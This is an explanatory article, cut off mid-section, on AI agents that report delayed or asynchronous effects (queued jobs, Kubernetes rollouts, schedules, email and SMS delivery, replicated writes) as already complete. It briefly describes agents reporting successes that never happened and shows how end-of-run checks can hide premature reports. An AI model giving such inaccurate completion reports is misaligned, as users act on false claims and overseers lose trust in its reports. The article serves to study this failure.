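# When AI agents report delayed and asynchronous effects as already complete

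## What is the difference between an accepted request and a finished effect?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools and reports to a user on what it did. Many of the systems behind those tools answer a request before they carry it out. For example, a cloud service queues a job, a hosting platform begins a deployment, or a mail relay accepts a message to forward. The reply arrives within a second or so, while the work may take minutes or hours. An agent that treats this reply as the outcome can tell its user that a website is live when the system is still building it, or when the build is about to fail. This is a premature completion report, a claim that an effect has occurred while it is still pending. "Pending" means that the system has accepted the request but the outcome is undecided or not yet observable.

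An agent can make this mistake without being dishonest and without any tool being broken. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) motivates better engineering around models with a more familiar failure, in which an agent hits an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. With delayed effects, there may be no obstacle. Every call can return normally and every reply can be accurate, yet the report is still wrong because it came too soon.

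### Agents, harnesses and final reports

On its own, a language model only turns text into text. The software around it is the harness, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes as controlling, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when execution may stop. De Macedo's narrower definition also requires at least one control mechanism, such as a verification step, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Without one, de Macedo argues, the system acts but nobody can tell whether it did what it claims.

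Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies either with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls. It stops when the model writes to the user instead. That last message is the final report, and one continuous run from the user's request to the final report is a session. (Vendors also use "session" for a conversation that a user can resume later.)

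Bolin's example of a final report is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Anthropic documents the same stopping rule for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models. The loop ends when the model produces a response with no tool calls. This rule depends on the form of the model's output, so a job still running on another machine does not keep the loop open unless the harness is built to wait for it.

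### Synchronous and asynchronous calls

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it, then runs the tests again and gets three passes. It writes that it has fixed the bug only after this second run. These calls are synchronous, meaning the tool finishes the work before it replies, so the reply can include the outcome.

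An asynchronous call replies before the work is finished, and one programming interface can contain both synchronous and asynchronous calls. *Async operations*, a documentation page from the communications company Twilio, lists a few requests, such as creating a configuration or deleting a conversation, that return at once and finish in the background. All other operations on the same service return their results immediately. For the background requests, the first reply contains an address where the caller can check the job's status, which is PENDING at first and eventually COMPLETED or FAILED. An identifier like this, which lets the caller find the job again, is called a job handle. COMPLETED and FAILED are terminal states, meaning that the system will not change them again.

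Thryv Labs' *Long-running operations*, a set of design guidelines adapted from Google's, explains that services reply before a slow task finishes because making users wait often serves them badly. It compares the early reply to a "promise" in programming, a token the caller can use later to fetch the result. Its sample reply to a request to publish a document contains an identifier, a creation time and the state "pending", but no published document, because none exists yet. Google Cloud's *Long-running operations* lists creating a dataset, deleting an endpoint and exporting a model as operations of this kind. In its sample record of a finished dataset creation, the last update comes about 21 seconds after the start, which is ample time for an agent to write a final report.

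### What HTTP status 202 means

The early reply in the Twilio and Thryv Labs examples has a standard name, 202 Accepted. It comes from HTTP, the protocol that browsers, servers and many programming interfaces use to exchange requests and responses. The governing text is *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (RFC Editor, 2022).

Every HTTP response carries a three-digit status code. RFC 9110 classes codes that begin with 2 as "successful", meaning that the server received, understood and accepted the request. A 200 means that the request has succeeded, and a 201 means that it has created a new resource. The weaker 202 means that the server has accepted the request for processing but has not finished processing it (Section 15.3.3). The server might never act on the request, because it may be disallowed when processing takes place.

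The standard calls the 202 response "intentionally noncommittal". It lets a server hand a request to another process, perhaps a batch job that runs once a day, without keeping the client's connection open until that process ends.

After a server replies with a 202, it cannot send another status code for the same request when the asynchronous work ends. HTTP permits any number of interim responses, whose codes begin with 1, but exactly one final response, and a 202 is final. RFC 9110 therefore recommends that the reply describe the job's current status and point to a status monitor. The client then has to check with a new request, repeated if necessary (polling), or the service has to send a separate message when the work ends (a callback).

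The distinction between 200 and 202 is also easily lost before the result reaches the model. The standard requires a client to treat a code it does not recognise as the generic code of its class, so a program that does not recognise 202 would handle it as 200. A tool that checks only for a leading 2 and then passes the word "success" to the model loses the same information. A service can also accept a request without returning 202. To cancel a running job at Google Cloud, a client sends a cancellation request and should get back a successful code and an empty response. Google Cloud's documentation warns that the cancellation may not succeed, so an agent cannot tell from that reply alone whether the job was cancelled.

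### The end-to-end argument

Engineers described this gap before the web existed. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with information available to the programs at either end of a communication network. The network alone can provide at most a partial version of such a function, though that may still be worth having for speed.

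Saltzer and colleagues consider acknowledgement of delivery perhaps the oldest instance of their argument. The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, returned a packet called "Request For Next Message" whenever it delivered a message. The packet helped to control congestion but was of little use to applications, because "all manner of disaster" might strike between the delivery of a message and the completion of the action it requested. An application needs to know whether the target acted on the message. Only the target application can supply that acknowledgement, which they word as "I did it" or "I didn't".

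"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" shows what a program must do before it can reliably report that it has copied a file from computer A to computer B. A disk may misread, software may garble the copy, the network may drop a packet, or either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these threats. So the program on B reads the finished copy back from disk, computes a checksum (a short value derived from the contents) and sends it to A. The file transfer program declares the transfer complete only if this checksum matches the original file's.

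Programmers at MIT assumed that transmission was reliable because their network checked every packet on each hop between gateways. But one gateway computer was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data internally, where no check applied. The fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

Saltzer and colleagues state a limit to their argument. Designers can build a target machine that takes responsibility for the action when it accepts the message, and for some applications that is enough. It is not enough where the target may fail or refuse, or where the action should go ahead only if other machines succeed at theirs. A 202 guarantees even less, because the server takes on no responsibility for the outcome.

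Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) apply this distinction to language-model agents in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They separate the response channel (what the agent sees) from the effect channel (what happened on the server). They represent a tool call as an action a, a response r, and the states of the world before and after, S and S′. Success depends on a postcondition C, a checkable statement about the world, with C(S′) = 1 if and only if all the expected effects are fully and correctly in place. For a task that activates a customer's account, the status must be "active" and an activation time must exist. The postcondition does not depend on the response r. By this definition, a report of success is premature if the expected effects are not yet in place, although Mansoor and colleagues focus mostly on the opposite error, in which a reply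 gets lost and the agent assumes failure and sends a second welcome email.

### Four moments and three early reports

Add a clock to the postcondition and a delayed action has four moments:

- the request, when the agent sends it
- the acceptance, when the system replies that it has taken the request on
- the effect, when the postcondition becomes true
- the report, when the agent tells the user

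A synchronous call returns its reply after the effect has happened, so anything the agent reports after the reply also comes after the effect. In an asynchronous call, the request is accepted before the effect happens, and the agent can report to the user before or after the effect. The two cases can look identical from inside the session, because in both the agent makes a call, gets a normal reply and sends the user a message.

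Sometimes the effect comes after the tool's reply. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, tested a browser tool on a page whose button schedules a database write five seconds after the click. In all three trials, the database held no record when the tool returned its normal reply to the click, and one record afterwards. Li does not call this a fault in the tool, since a successful click doesn't guarantee that every timer on the page has run out. Three trials on a purpose-built page show that this ordering occurs with real software, but not how common it is.

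An accepted request sometimes never produces its effect. The guidelines from Thryv Labs distinguish errors that prevent a job from starting, which the service must return in its reply to the request, from errors during execution, which appear only in the job's status record. An agent that reads only the first reply will catch a malformed request but miss a job that crashes two minutes into its run.

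In the remaining case, the effect occurs and is then undone. Li delayed a command that stages a change in Git, a version-control system, and let a repeat of the command succeed. Li then ran a reset, which removes the change from the staging area. After the reset had returned successfully, the delayed original resumed and staged the change again. An agent that reported a clean staging area right after the reset would have been briefly correct, but the report still counts as early because the original command was pending and could still change the staging area.

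### Why a later check can hide the error

Suppose an agent starts a job whose duration follows an exponential distribution with a median of 4 minutes. The job succeeds 95% of the time, whatever its duration, and a successful effect stays in place. The agent sees that the request was accepted and reports "done" after 30 seconds.

The probability that the job has ended within t minutes is 1 − 2^(−t/4). For half a minute this is 1 − 2^(−0.125), or 8.3%. The effect exists only if the job has ended and succeeded, so the report is true at that moment with probability 0.95 × 0.083, about 8%. The runs divide as follows.

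| Job at the moment of the report | Share of runs | What a check the next day finds |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in success | 7.9% | Effect in place |
| Still running, will succeed | 87.1% | Effect in place |
| Still running, will fail | 4.6% | No effect |
| Ended in failure | 0.4% | No effect |

A reviewer who looks the next day finds the effect in place in 95% of runs. This figure measures how reliable the job is, though the reviewer might reasonably take it for the accuracy of the agent's reports. About eleven in twelve of the reports that pass this check were false when the agent made them. An agent that waited for a terminal state before reporting would get the same 95%, so a score based on final effects cannot distinguish the two agents.

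The difference matters a good deal to the user. Job times follow an exponential distribution, so a job still running at 30 seconds has a median of four minutes left, the same as when it started. In that time, a user who has been told the job is done may send customers to a page that does not exist, or delete the old copy of some data before the new one is ready. In the 5% of runs that fail, the patient agent reports the failure, but the hasty agent has already told the user that nothing is left to do.

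Waiting a fixed time before reporting is a poor remedy. The agent would have to wait 17 minutes for an unchecked "done" to be true 90% of the time, and no wait could make it true more than 95% of the time. The exponential distribution also favors early reports, because it allows some jobs to finish almost instantly. If every job took at least a minute, the report at 30 seconds would never be true, but the next day's check would still find the effect 95% of the time.

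Catching the error requires a record of when the agent made its claim and what was true at that time. In Li's file-writing experiment, an original write stalled, a retry succeeded and returned normally, and then the original resumed, emptying the file before filling it again. In all three runs that retried without waiting for the original, an independent read after the successful reply found an empty file. A check made only at the end would have passed all three runs, because the contents were correct again by then.

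## What can still go wrong after a job, deployment or schedule has been accepted?

The job in the last worked example could only end once, in success or failure. In real systems, after the request has been accepted, a queued job may run twice, a deployment may stall while the website stays up on its old version, and a schedule may work for a month and then stop. The kind of work determines where an agent has to look for the outcome.

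### How a queued job can run twice

A message queue stores requests for work until a program called a worker collects them. A shop's website can use a queue to confirm an order at once and leave the invoice to another machine. Amazon SQS (Simple Queue Service), run by Amazon's cloud company AWS, is one example.

An agent adds a job to an Amazon SQS queue by sending a message that describes the work. According to AWS's *SendMessage*, the reply to a successful call contains an identifier for the message and checksums for confirming that SQS received the text correctly. The status code is 200 (OK) rather than 202 (Accepted), which is accurate because the request was only to store the message. AWS's *Amazon SQS standard queues* says the service copies the message to several availability zones (separate groups of data centers) before it replies. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the message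 will survive the loss of a machine, but it doesn't show that the job will run, because SQS sends the same reply when no worker is running.

When a worker collects a message, SQS keeps the message but hides it from other workers for a period called the visibility timeout. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* gives the default as 30 seconds. The worker must delete the message when it finishes the job. If the timeout ends first, the message reappears and another worker can take it. This allows a job to be retried after a worker crashes. But SQS can't distinguish a crashed worker from a slow one, because in both cases the message hasn't been deleted, so a second worker can take the message while the first is still working on it.

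AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a job that takes 10 seconds in a queue with a timeout of 2 seconds. When the timeout expires, the message reappears in the queue, and a second worker receives it while the first is still working on it. If a free worker always takes the message as soon as it reappears, workers start at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, so five copies of the job are running before the first one finishes. If the job charges a credit card, the customer may pay five times even though every worker ran correctly.

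A long timeout delays recovery when a worker crashes. If the timeout is 15 minutes and the worker crashes after one second, the job sits untouched for almost 15 minutes while the queue treats it as in progress. When job durations vary, AWS suggests that the worker start with a shorter timeout and keep extending it, up to a limit of 12 hours after it first received the message.

Even a well-chosen timeout does not rule out duplicates. SQS keeps copies of each message on several servers, and according to AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery*, one of those servers may be unavailable when a worker deletes the message. The copy on that server survives and can come back, so a finished job can run again. AWS advises developers to make their jobs idempotent, meaning that a second run does no harm.

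SQS also offers first-in-first-out (FIFO) queues, which "don't introduce duplicate messages", according to AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS*. However, if a sender repeats a message's deduplication identifier within five minutes, SQS accepts the second message but never delivers it. A queue can derive this identifier from the message body alone. With such a queue, if a user asks for two identical test orders a minute apart, both calls return normally but only one order goes through.

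### How a queued job can fail for good

Some jobs fail on every attempt, perhaps because they refer to a file that does not exist. SQS keeps a job's message for four days by default and 14 days at most, according to KodeKloud's *SQS Settings demo*, a lesson from a course for developers. It then deletes the message, whether or not a worker has done the work.

Developers usually add a dead-letter queue, a second queue for messages that workers repeatedly fail to finish. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* describes the maxReceiveCount setting, which limits how many times workers can receive a message before SQS moves it there. AWS warns that viewing a message in its web console counts toward this limit, so someone checking whether a job is waiting may help move it to the dead-letter queue.

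A message can end up in the dead-letter queue even though its job succeeded. Suppose the 10-second job with the 2-second timeout from the earlier example has a limit of three receives. Workers receive the message at 0, 2 and 4 seconds, and it is due to move to the dead-letter queue at 6 seconds. The three workers then complete the job successfully at 10, 12 and 14 seconds, while its message is in the dead-letter queue.

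The record of a failed job in a dead-letter queue also expires. For standard queues, SQS counts a message's age from when it was first queued, even after it moves to a dead-letter queue. In AWS's example, a message that spends one day in the original queue lasts only three more days in a dead-letter queue with a four-day retention period. If both queues keep messages for four days and a job fails for three and a half days before its message is moved, the message stays in the dead-letter queue for only half a day.

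If the agent checks later and the message is no longer visible in the queue, a worker may have finished the job and deleted the message. But a worker may also still be holding it, or SQS may have moved it to the dead-letter queue or deleted it at the end of its retention period. Even if a worker requested the deletion, the job may be unfinished, because a badly written worker can do that before it starts the work. To confirm completion, the agent needs to check the effect itself or a completion record that the worker writes under the job's identifier. It should also check that the effect happened the right number of times, such as finding exactly one invoice if the user wanted one.

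### What "image updated" means in Kubernetes

A deployment puts a new version of a program into service. Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines, clearly separates the request for a deployment from its effect. The user describes a desired state, such as ten running copies of a web server at a given version. This description is the spec, the actual state is the status, and Kubernetes keeps working to make the two match. Each copy, called a replica, runs from an image, a package that contains the program. The stored object that describes the whole set of replicas is a Deployment.

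An agent can change the version with one command in kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes. The API server, which handles such requests, stores the new spec, and the command prints a line ending in "image updated". In Kubernetes' *Deployments*, this line appears after three different requests. The first changes the version to 1.16.1 and works. The second contains a typo, 1.161, and the rollout gets stuck because the machines cannot fetch that image. The third goes to a Deployment that an operator has paused, so no rollout begins. The line is accurate in all three cases because the image named in the spec has changed.

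A background program called a controller then gradually replaces the old replicas. The maxUnavailable setting limits how far the number of available replicas may fall below the target, and maxSurge limits how far the total may rise above it. Both default to 25% of the target. Kubernetes rounds maxUnavailable down and maxSurge up.

### Ten replicas and an image that cannot start

A user switches a Kubernetes Deployment to an image that the machines cannot fetch. The Deployment has 10 replicas, a maxUnavailable of 2 and a maxSurge of 3, which are the values the defaults give at this size.

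A rollout of 10 replicas that allows two to be unavailable and three extra to exist must keep at least eight available and can have at most 13 in total. The controller can therefore stop two old replicas and create five new ones, but none of the five starts. Stopping another old replica would leave fewer than eight available, and creating another new one would bring the total above 13, so the rollout stalls. Nine seconds in, the sample output lists eight old replicas, all ready, and five new ones, none ready.

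Suppose the agent then checks the website. The page loads normally because all the replicas that can answer run the old version. The agent could send a hundred requests without reaching the new one. It might then report the site "deployed and healthy". The site is healthy, but the new version isn't serving it. The limits exist to keep the service up when a new version is broken, so a healthy response is about as likely after a failed rollout as after a successful one, and it hardly helps to tell them apart.

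GitHub's *Incident with Actions* (2025) describes an outage on June 5, 2025, during which every site of one common type on GitHub Pages, a website-hosting service, failed to deploy. Existing pages still loaded, so anyone who opened such a site to check a deployment would have found it working, but with the old content.

Asking the service for its version number helps, but one answer is not enough. Suppose the five new replicas had started and were sharing traffic evenly with the eight old ones. A single request would have a 5 in 13 (38%) chance of reaching the new version. An answer from the new version would show only that at least one replica was running it.

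The summary counts can also mislead. OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, defines the count of available replicas to include every working replica in the Deployment, old or new. The "up-to-date" count covers replicas created from the new description, even if they have never started. In the stuck rollout, these counts are 8 and 5, and no replica is in both. The Kubernetes example continues with an automatic increase of the target to 15. The controller assigns three of the extra replicas to the old version and two to the new one, and the next summary shows 15 desired, 7 up to date and 8 available. The last two counts happen to add up to 15, but no replica of the new version is running.

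### Reading the status of a rollout

An agent that reads the status too soon after making a change may be reading about the previous rollout, which may have succeeded. It should therefore first check whether the status refers to the latest request. Kubernetes numbers each version of the spec (its generation), and the controller records the latest number it has seen as observedGeneration. *KEP-1623* (2020), a Kubernetes design proposal for status fields, gives the example of a status entry that is out of date because it was set at generation 9 and the spec is now at generation 12.

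The status also contains conditions, which are named statements marked True, False or Unknown. The Available condition is True when enough replicas are working, so it is True for the stuck rollout, which has exactly the eight it needs. The Progressing condition is True during a rollout and stays True after it completes, so a reader has to check the stated reason to tell which is the case. "ReplicaSetUpdated" means work continues, and "NewReplicaSetAvailable" means the rollout is complete.

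If a rollout makes no progress for the time set in progressDeadlineSeconds (600 seconds by default), the controller changes Progressing to False and gives the reason "ProgressDeadlineExceeded". With the default setting, a tool that checks only that both conditions are True would therefore pass a stuck rollout for about ten minutes.

After the deadline passes, Kubernetes reports that the rollout has stalled but keeps trying to complete it, and does not restore the old version. In another Kubernetes example, a rollout stalls because the user has reached a resource quota, and it can still complete once someone frees up room. Because "ProgressDeadlineExceeded" is not a terminal state, an agent that reports a final failure at this point may also be wrong.

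The command "kubectl rollout status" combines these signals. In the source code from Kubernetes (2016), it goes through the following checks in order:

1. The controller has seen the latest spec.
2. The progress deadline has not passed.
3. The number of updated replicas has reached the target.
4. No old replicas remain.
5. All the updated replicas are available.

The command prints "successfully rolled out" and exits with code 0, the usual signal of success, only after its checks pass. In the 10-replica case, it stops at the third check and keeps printing that 5 out of 10 new replicas have been updated. After the deadline, it exits with code 1. If the harness cuts off commands after two minutes, the agent sees only the waiting message.

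This command is much better evidence than a healthy web page, but it can report success for a different rollout from the one the agent intended. By default, it follows the latest rollout, as Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout status* notes. If a colleague reverses the change while the agent is watching, the success message refers to the restored old version. The agent can prevent this by naming the revision it wants to follow. A rollout also begins only when the description of the replicas changes. If an agent uploads a new build under the same image name and resubmits the same configuration, no rollout starts, and the command reports success at once because the previous rollout is complete. Kubernetes does not apply the progress deadline to a paused Deployment, so the command could wait indefinitely unless the agent sets a time limit.

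Occasionally the status itself is inconsistent. *Deployment rollout status not reliable when using status.conditions* (sicavz, 2024) describes a Deployment whose previous rollout had exceeded its deadline. After a new change, observedGeneration moved from 1 to 2 within four milliseconds, but the conditions still described the old failure. The developer's software therefore treated the new rollout as failed before it had begun. Someone else could reproduce the problem only when replicas of the new image had existed before, so it may be rare. Since "kubectl rollout status" checks the deadline before it counts replicas, it could return the same false failure. A leftover success would be less likely to cause an error, because the command would go on to count the replicas.

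A deployment can also fail after its rollout completes. By default, a replica counts as available as soon as it is ready, even if it crashes a minute later. The crash affects only the Available condition and the replica counts, while the Progressing condition stays True. To tell whether a deployment worked, an agent needs to confirm that the rollout of the right revision completed, then check that the running service does what the user asked for.

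### How a schedule can miss a run

A system that accepts a schedule has accepted a rule, and the effects the user cares about come later, with each run. An agent that sets up a nightly backup gets confirmation immediately, possibly many hours before the first backup is due.

A Kubernetes CronJob creates a new job at each scheduled time. The documentation page *CronJob* says this happens only "approximately once" per scheduled time, because the system sometimes creates two jobs or none. Kubernetes also skips a run if it can't start by a deadline the user has set, or if the user forbids overlapping runs and the previous one is still working. A start deadline under 10 seconds may prevent runs altogether, because the controller checks only every 10 seconds.

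An operator can also suspend a schedule. If the schedule has no starting deadline, Kubernetes starts the missed jobs as soon as the operator lifts the suspension. A backup planned for 3 a.m. might then run in the middle of the working day.

If the controller finds after a long outage that it has missed more than 100 start times, it logs an error and does not start the job to catch up. In Kubernetes' example, a job is due every minute from 8:30, and the controller is down from 8:29 to 10:21. With no starting deadline, the job does not start. With a deadline of 200 seconds, the controller counts only the three starts missed in the last 200 seconds and runs the job at 10:22. An hourly job would reach the same limit only after an outage of more than four days.

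GitHub Actions runs scripts, called workflows, for projects hosted on GitHub. As of 2024, GitHub warned in its documentation that scheduled runs may start late under high load, and that it may drop some queued jobs if the load is high enough. Busy times include the start of every hour, which is when an agent is likely to schedule a job if a user asks for it to run "every hour" or "at midnight".

Upptime, a tool that monitors websites through GitHub Actions, requested a run every 5 minutes. Upptime's *GitHub Actions workflow not triggering at scheduled time* (2021) reports that one user saw a run about every 18 minutes, or roughly 80 a day instead of 288. This is a single observation, and GitHub has since listed "updates to schedule reliability" among its plans for early 2026.

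Large disruptions still occur. In the June 2025 outage, which lasted about 90 minutes, 47.2% of workflow runs started late and 21.0% failed. On January 20, 2026, a change in the load from scheduled jobs slowed workflows that people had started by hand. GitHub's *Run start delays in Actions* (2026) reports that about 23% of runs were late at the peak, by 11 minutes on average, although all of them eventually completed.

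GitHub also disables scheduled workflows in a public repository (a project whose files anyone can see) after 60 days without activity. If nobody touches a finished project, a weekly check would run eight times and then stop. In a fork, which is a user's copy of a public repository, scheduled workflows are off by default, so an agent working there can save a valid schedule that never runs.

Time zone errors are harder to notice, because the job runs and succeeds but at the wrong hour. If a CronJob does not name a time zone, Kubernetes uses the local time of the machine that runs the controller, which may differ from the user's. GitHub ran all schedules in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) until March 2026, when it added a time zone setting (GitHub, 2026). Before that, a job set for 9:00 ran at 5 a.m. in New York in summer and at 4 a.m. in winter.

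### Why one successful run does not establish the next

Each run depends on conditions at its own start time. A machine must be free, the controller must be working, the schedule must still be active and the credentials must be valid. Suppose an agent sets up a nightly backup with an access token that expires after 30 days. The backup works for a month and then can't log in, though nobody has changed the schedule or the script.

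A first success rules out some lasting faults, such as a misspelled command, but it is weak evidence of reliability. A schedule that fails half of its runs would pass a single trial half the time. If each nightly run independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of 30 successes in a row is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an expired token or a disabled schedule stops every later run too. If the agent tests the job by starting it by hand, it tests the script but not the trigger.

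A CronJob's history can also be misleading. By default, Kubernetes keeps only the last three successful jobs and the last failed one. If a nightly backup succeeds only one night in ten, after 30 nights the history shows three successes and one failure, although the backup failed 27 times. A careful reader would notice the problem from the gaps between the dates. Since version 1.32, Kubernetes has also attached the originally scheduled time to each job, so a monitoring program can compare the jobs it finds with the schedule.

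A schedule as a whole never reaches a final success. When an agent schedules a nightly backup, it can confirm straight away that the rule exists, is active and has the right time zone, but no one can confirm that a given night's backup exists until after that run is due.

| Deferred work | What acceptance proves | What can still go wrong | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued job (Amazon SQS) | SQS has stored the message | No worker collects it, several workers run it, or every attempt fails | The intended result exists, in the right number |
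| Deployment (Kubernetes) | The API server has stored the new desired state | The new version cannot start while the old one keeps serving, or no rollout begins | The rollout of the right revision is complete, and the running service shows the intended change |
| Scheduled task (CronJob, GitHub Actions) | The rule exists | Any run can be late, missing, at the wrong hour or unable to log in | The result of each run exists by a set time after that run was due |

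## When has a message arrived, and when is a database write visible?

Jobs, deployments and schedules run inside the system that accepted them, so an agent can usually ask that system how they ended. But an email travels through other organizations' machines, and a database write spreads from one copy of the data to the rest. In both cases, part of the effect happens away from the machine that accepted the request, sometimes where the agent can't check it.

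### What the reply to a send call proves

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to a supplier. The agent calls Amazon SES (Simple Email Service), which sends email for other programs. According to AWS's *How email sending works in Amazon SES*, SES accepts a valid request and returns a message ID, then assembles the email, scans it for viruses and sends it. SES usually makes the first delivery attempt within milliseconds.

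The message ID shows only that SES has accepted the request. AWS notes that SES may never send the email, for example because the attachment contains a virus or the agent used a template with invalid personalization. SES also keeps a list of addresses that have recently returned a permanent rejection for mail from any of its customers. If the supplier's address is on that list, SES does not attempt delivery but still counts the email as a "send", according to AWS's *InsightsEvent*.

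AWS tells customers in its troubleshooting advice that after a successful request "your email will be sent". That is usually true, but an agent that relied on it would report some emails as sent when SES had stopped them.

### What a 250 reply commits a mail server to

SES passes the contract to the supplier's mail server using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which Klensin (2008) specifies in RFC 5321. If the server accepts the message, it replies with the code 250, which the standard describes as "Requested mail action okay, completed". The completed action is the transfer from one server to the next, and the receiving server may be a relay that still has to pass the message on.

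A 250 is a stronger commitment than HTTP's 202. A server that sends it after receiving the message text accepts responsibility for delivering the message, retrying after temporary problems, and notifying the sender if delivery fails. It must not lose the message just because it crashes later. Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2025), a draft replacement for the standard, calls this a "formal handoff of responsibility". But a server can meet the standard without getting the contract to the supplier, if it tries for five days and then returns a failure notice.

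A server can also reply 250 when delivery partly fails. If the agent addresses the contract to three people and the server finds it can deliver to only two, the standard requires an OK reply for the whole message. The server then sends a separate notice about the third person.

Klensin recommends that a server keep retrying for at least four to five days, generally waiting at least 30 minutes between attempts. He suggests two attempts in the first hour and then one every two or three hours. Delivery of a contract that the agent sends on Monday morning can therefore fail on Saturday morning, long after the session has ended. Shorter delays can happen even when nothing is broken. AWS explains that some email providers temporarily reject mail from servers they don't know and accept it on a later attempt, a defense against spam called greylisting.

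A failure notice goes to the return address on the message's envelope, the routing information sent with the message. If that address belongs to a mailbox the agent cannot read, the agent will not learn of the failure even if it is still running. Servers can also drop mail without sending a notice. Klensin acknowledges that this is allowed in practice, but calls it "extremely dangerous" and would reserve it for mail that is almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. If someone is watching the return address, the absence of a failure notice is fairly good evidence of delivery after a week, but almost none after a minute.

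### Five kinds of delivery notice

*An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications* (RFC 3464; Moore and Vaudreuil, 2003) defines a machine-readable format for email delivery notices. Each notice gives one of five results for each recipient.

| Result | What has happened | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| failed | The server has given up on this recipient | No further notice |
| delayed | The server has not delivered the message but will keep trying | Another delay, a delivery or a failure |
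| delivered | The message has reached the recipient's address | No further notice |
| relayed | The message has passed into a system that takes no responsibility for confirming delivery | Possibly nothing, even if delivery succeeds |
| expanded | The message has reached a shared address, and the server has forwarded it to several others | Delays or failures for those others |

"Delivered" is a terminal state, but it does not mean anyone has read the message. For a mailing list, it means only that the message reached the list's address, and individual subscribers may still not receive it.

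An agent should read the result in the notice, such as "delayed" or "failed", and not rely on the numeric status code next to it. A code that begins with 4 means a temporary failure. In Moore and Vaudreuil's example, a server can't look up the recipient's domain, so it sends a "delayed" notice after a few hours and a "failed" notice after a few days. Both notices have a code beginning with 4 because the cause is the same. An agent that looked only at the code could tell the user that the server was still trying when it had stopped. A "delayed" notice may also include the date the server expects to stop trying, which the agent can use to judge how long the outcome could remain open.

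A sender can request a notice of successful delivery, but such requests "have not been widely implemented and deployed" (Klensin and Murchison, 2026, *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*). An agent that gets no confirmation usually can't tell whether the message failed to arrive or the other system doesn't send confirmations.

SES sends its own notifications, in which "delivery" means that SES has handed the email to the recipient's mail server. This is weaker than "delivered" in RFC 3464. The sample record in AWS's *Amazon SNS notification contents for Amazon SES* shows a delivery 546 milliseconds after SES accepted the request, but the receiving server had only replied "250 ok: Message 64111812 accepted". That server can still reject the email after further processing, so a bounce notification can follow a delivery notification for the same recipient.

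After the other server replies with a 250, SES has no information about what happens to the email, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, a forum for AWS customers. The server may hold the email for a while or file it as spam. If the contract goes to the spam folder, every record available to the agent can still show success.

### How SMS statuses compare

Text messages have similar stages. When an agent sends one through Twilio, the first response contains a status code of 200 and an identifier. This identifier is a record that Twilio has created the message, according to Twilio's *Best Practices for Messaging Delivery Status Logging*. The message then moves through a series of statuses, which Twilio's *Describing SMS and MMS Message Statuses* defines:

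- **queued**: Twilio has received the request
- **sending**: Twilio is passing the message on
- **sent**: the next network in the chain has accepted it
- **delivered**: the carrier has confirmed delivery, as has the phone itself where that information is available
- **undelivered**: a receipt reports that the message did not arrive, perhaps because the carrier filtered it or the phone was unavailable
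- **failed**: Twilio could not send the message

The status "sent" is the easiest to misread. It usually changes to "delivered" or "undelivered" within seconds or minutes, so the outcome is pending at first. But some carriers never return a delivery receipt. Picture messages from ordinary US and Canadian numbers often stay at "sent", and Twilio considers a further update unlikely after 72 hours. An agent that polls until it sees a final status may never stop, so it needs a time limit after which it treats the outcome as unknown. Callbacks can also go missing, so Twilio advises customers to look up any message that has no final status after 12 hours.

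Another provider may use the same word differently. At SignalWire, "delivered" means the receiving carrier has confirmed that the message entered its network, but the message may not have reached a phone.

### Accepted, delivered, read and acted on

The user who wanted the contract sent may care whether a provider accepted it, whether it reached the supplier, whether someone read it, or whether someone signed it. The sender can observe less at each successive stage.

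| Stage | Email through SES | SMS through Twilio |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Yes, from the message ID | Yes, from the message ID |
| Delivered | Only as far as the recipient's mail server | If the carrier sends a receipt |
| Read | Sometimes, from an "open" event | No |
| Acted on | From a click, a reply or the result itself | From a reply or the result itself |

SES can report that a recipient has opened an email or clicked a link, according to AWS's *EventDestination*. An open shows that the email appeared in a mail program, but it can't confirm that someone has read a ten-page contract. Twilio reports a "read" status for WhatsApp messages but not for SMS.

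A delivery notice cannot show that the supplier has signed the contract. If the user wants it signed, the signature is the postcondition the agent has to check.

### What eventual consistency promises

A database often keeps copies of its data on several machines so that it can survive losing one and answer requests quickly. These copies are called replicas, but unlike replicas in Kubernetes, they are copies of data rather than of a running program. When an agent changes a record, the database may reply after updating one replica and then update the others in the background.

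Many such databases offer eventual consistency, which Werner Vogels of Amazon popularized in articles such as *Eventually Consistent* (2008) on All Things Distributed. If nobody updates an item again, all reads will eventually return its last value. This guarantee has no deadline, so the agent's next read may return the old value, and so may the user's.

The inconsistency window is the time between an update and the moment when every reader is sure to see it. If nothing fails, its length depends on communication delays, system load and the number of replicas, as Pallickara explains in the university lecture *Eventual Consistency & Dynamo*. A wait that is long enough under light load may therefore be too short when the system is busy.

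### Three replicas and one write

Three numbers determine whether a read can miss a completed write. N is the number of replicas, W is the number that must store a write before the database confirms it, and R is the number it contacts for each read.

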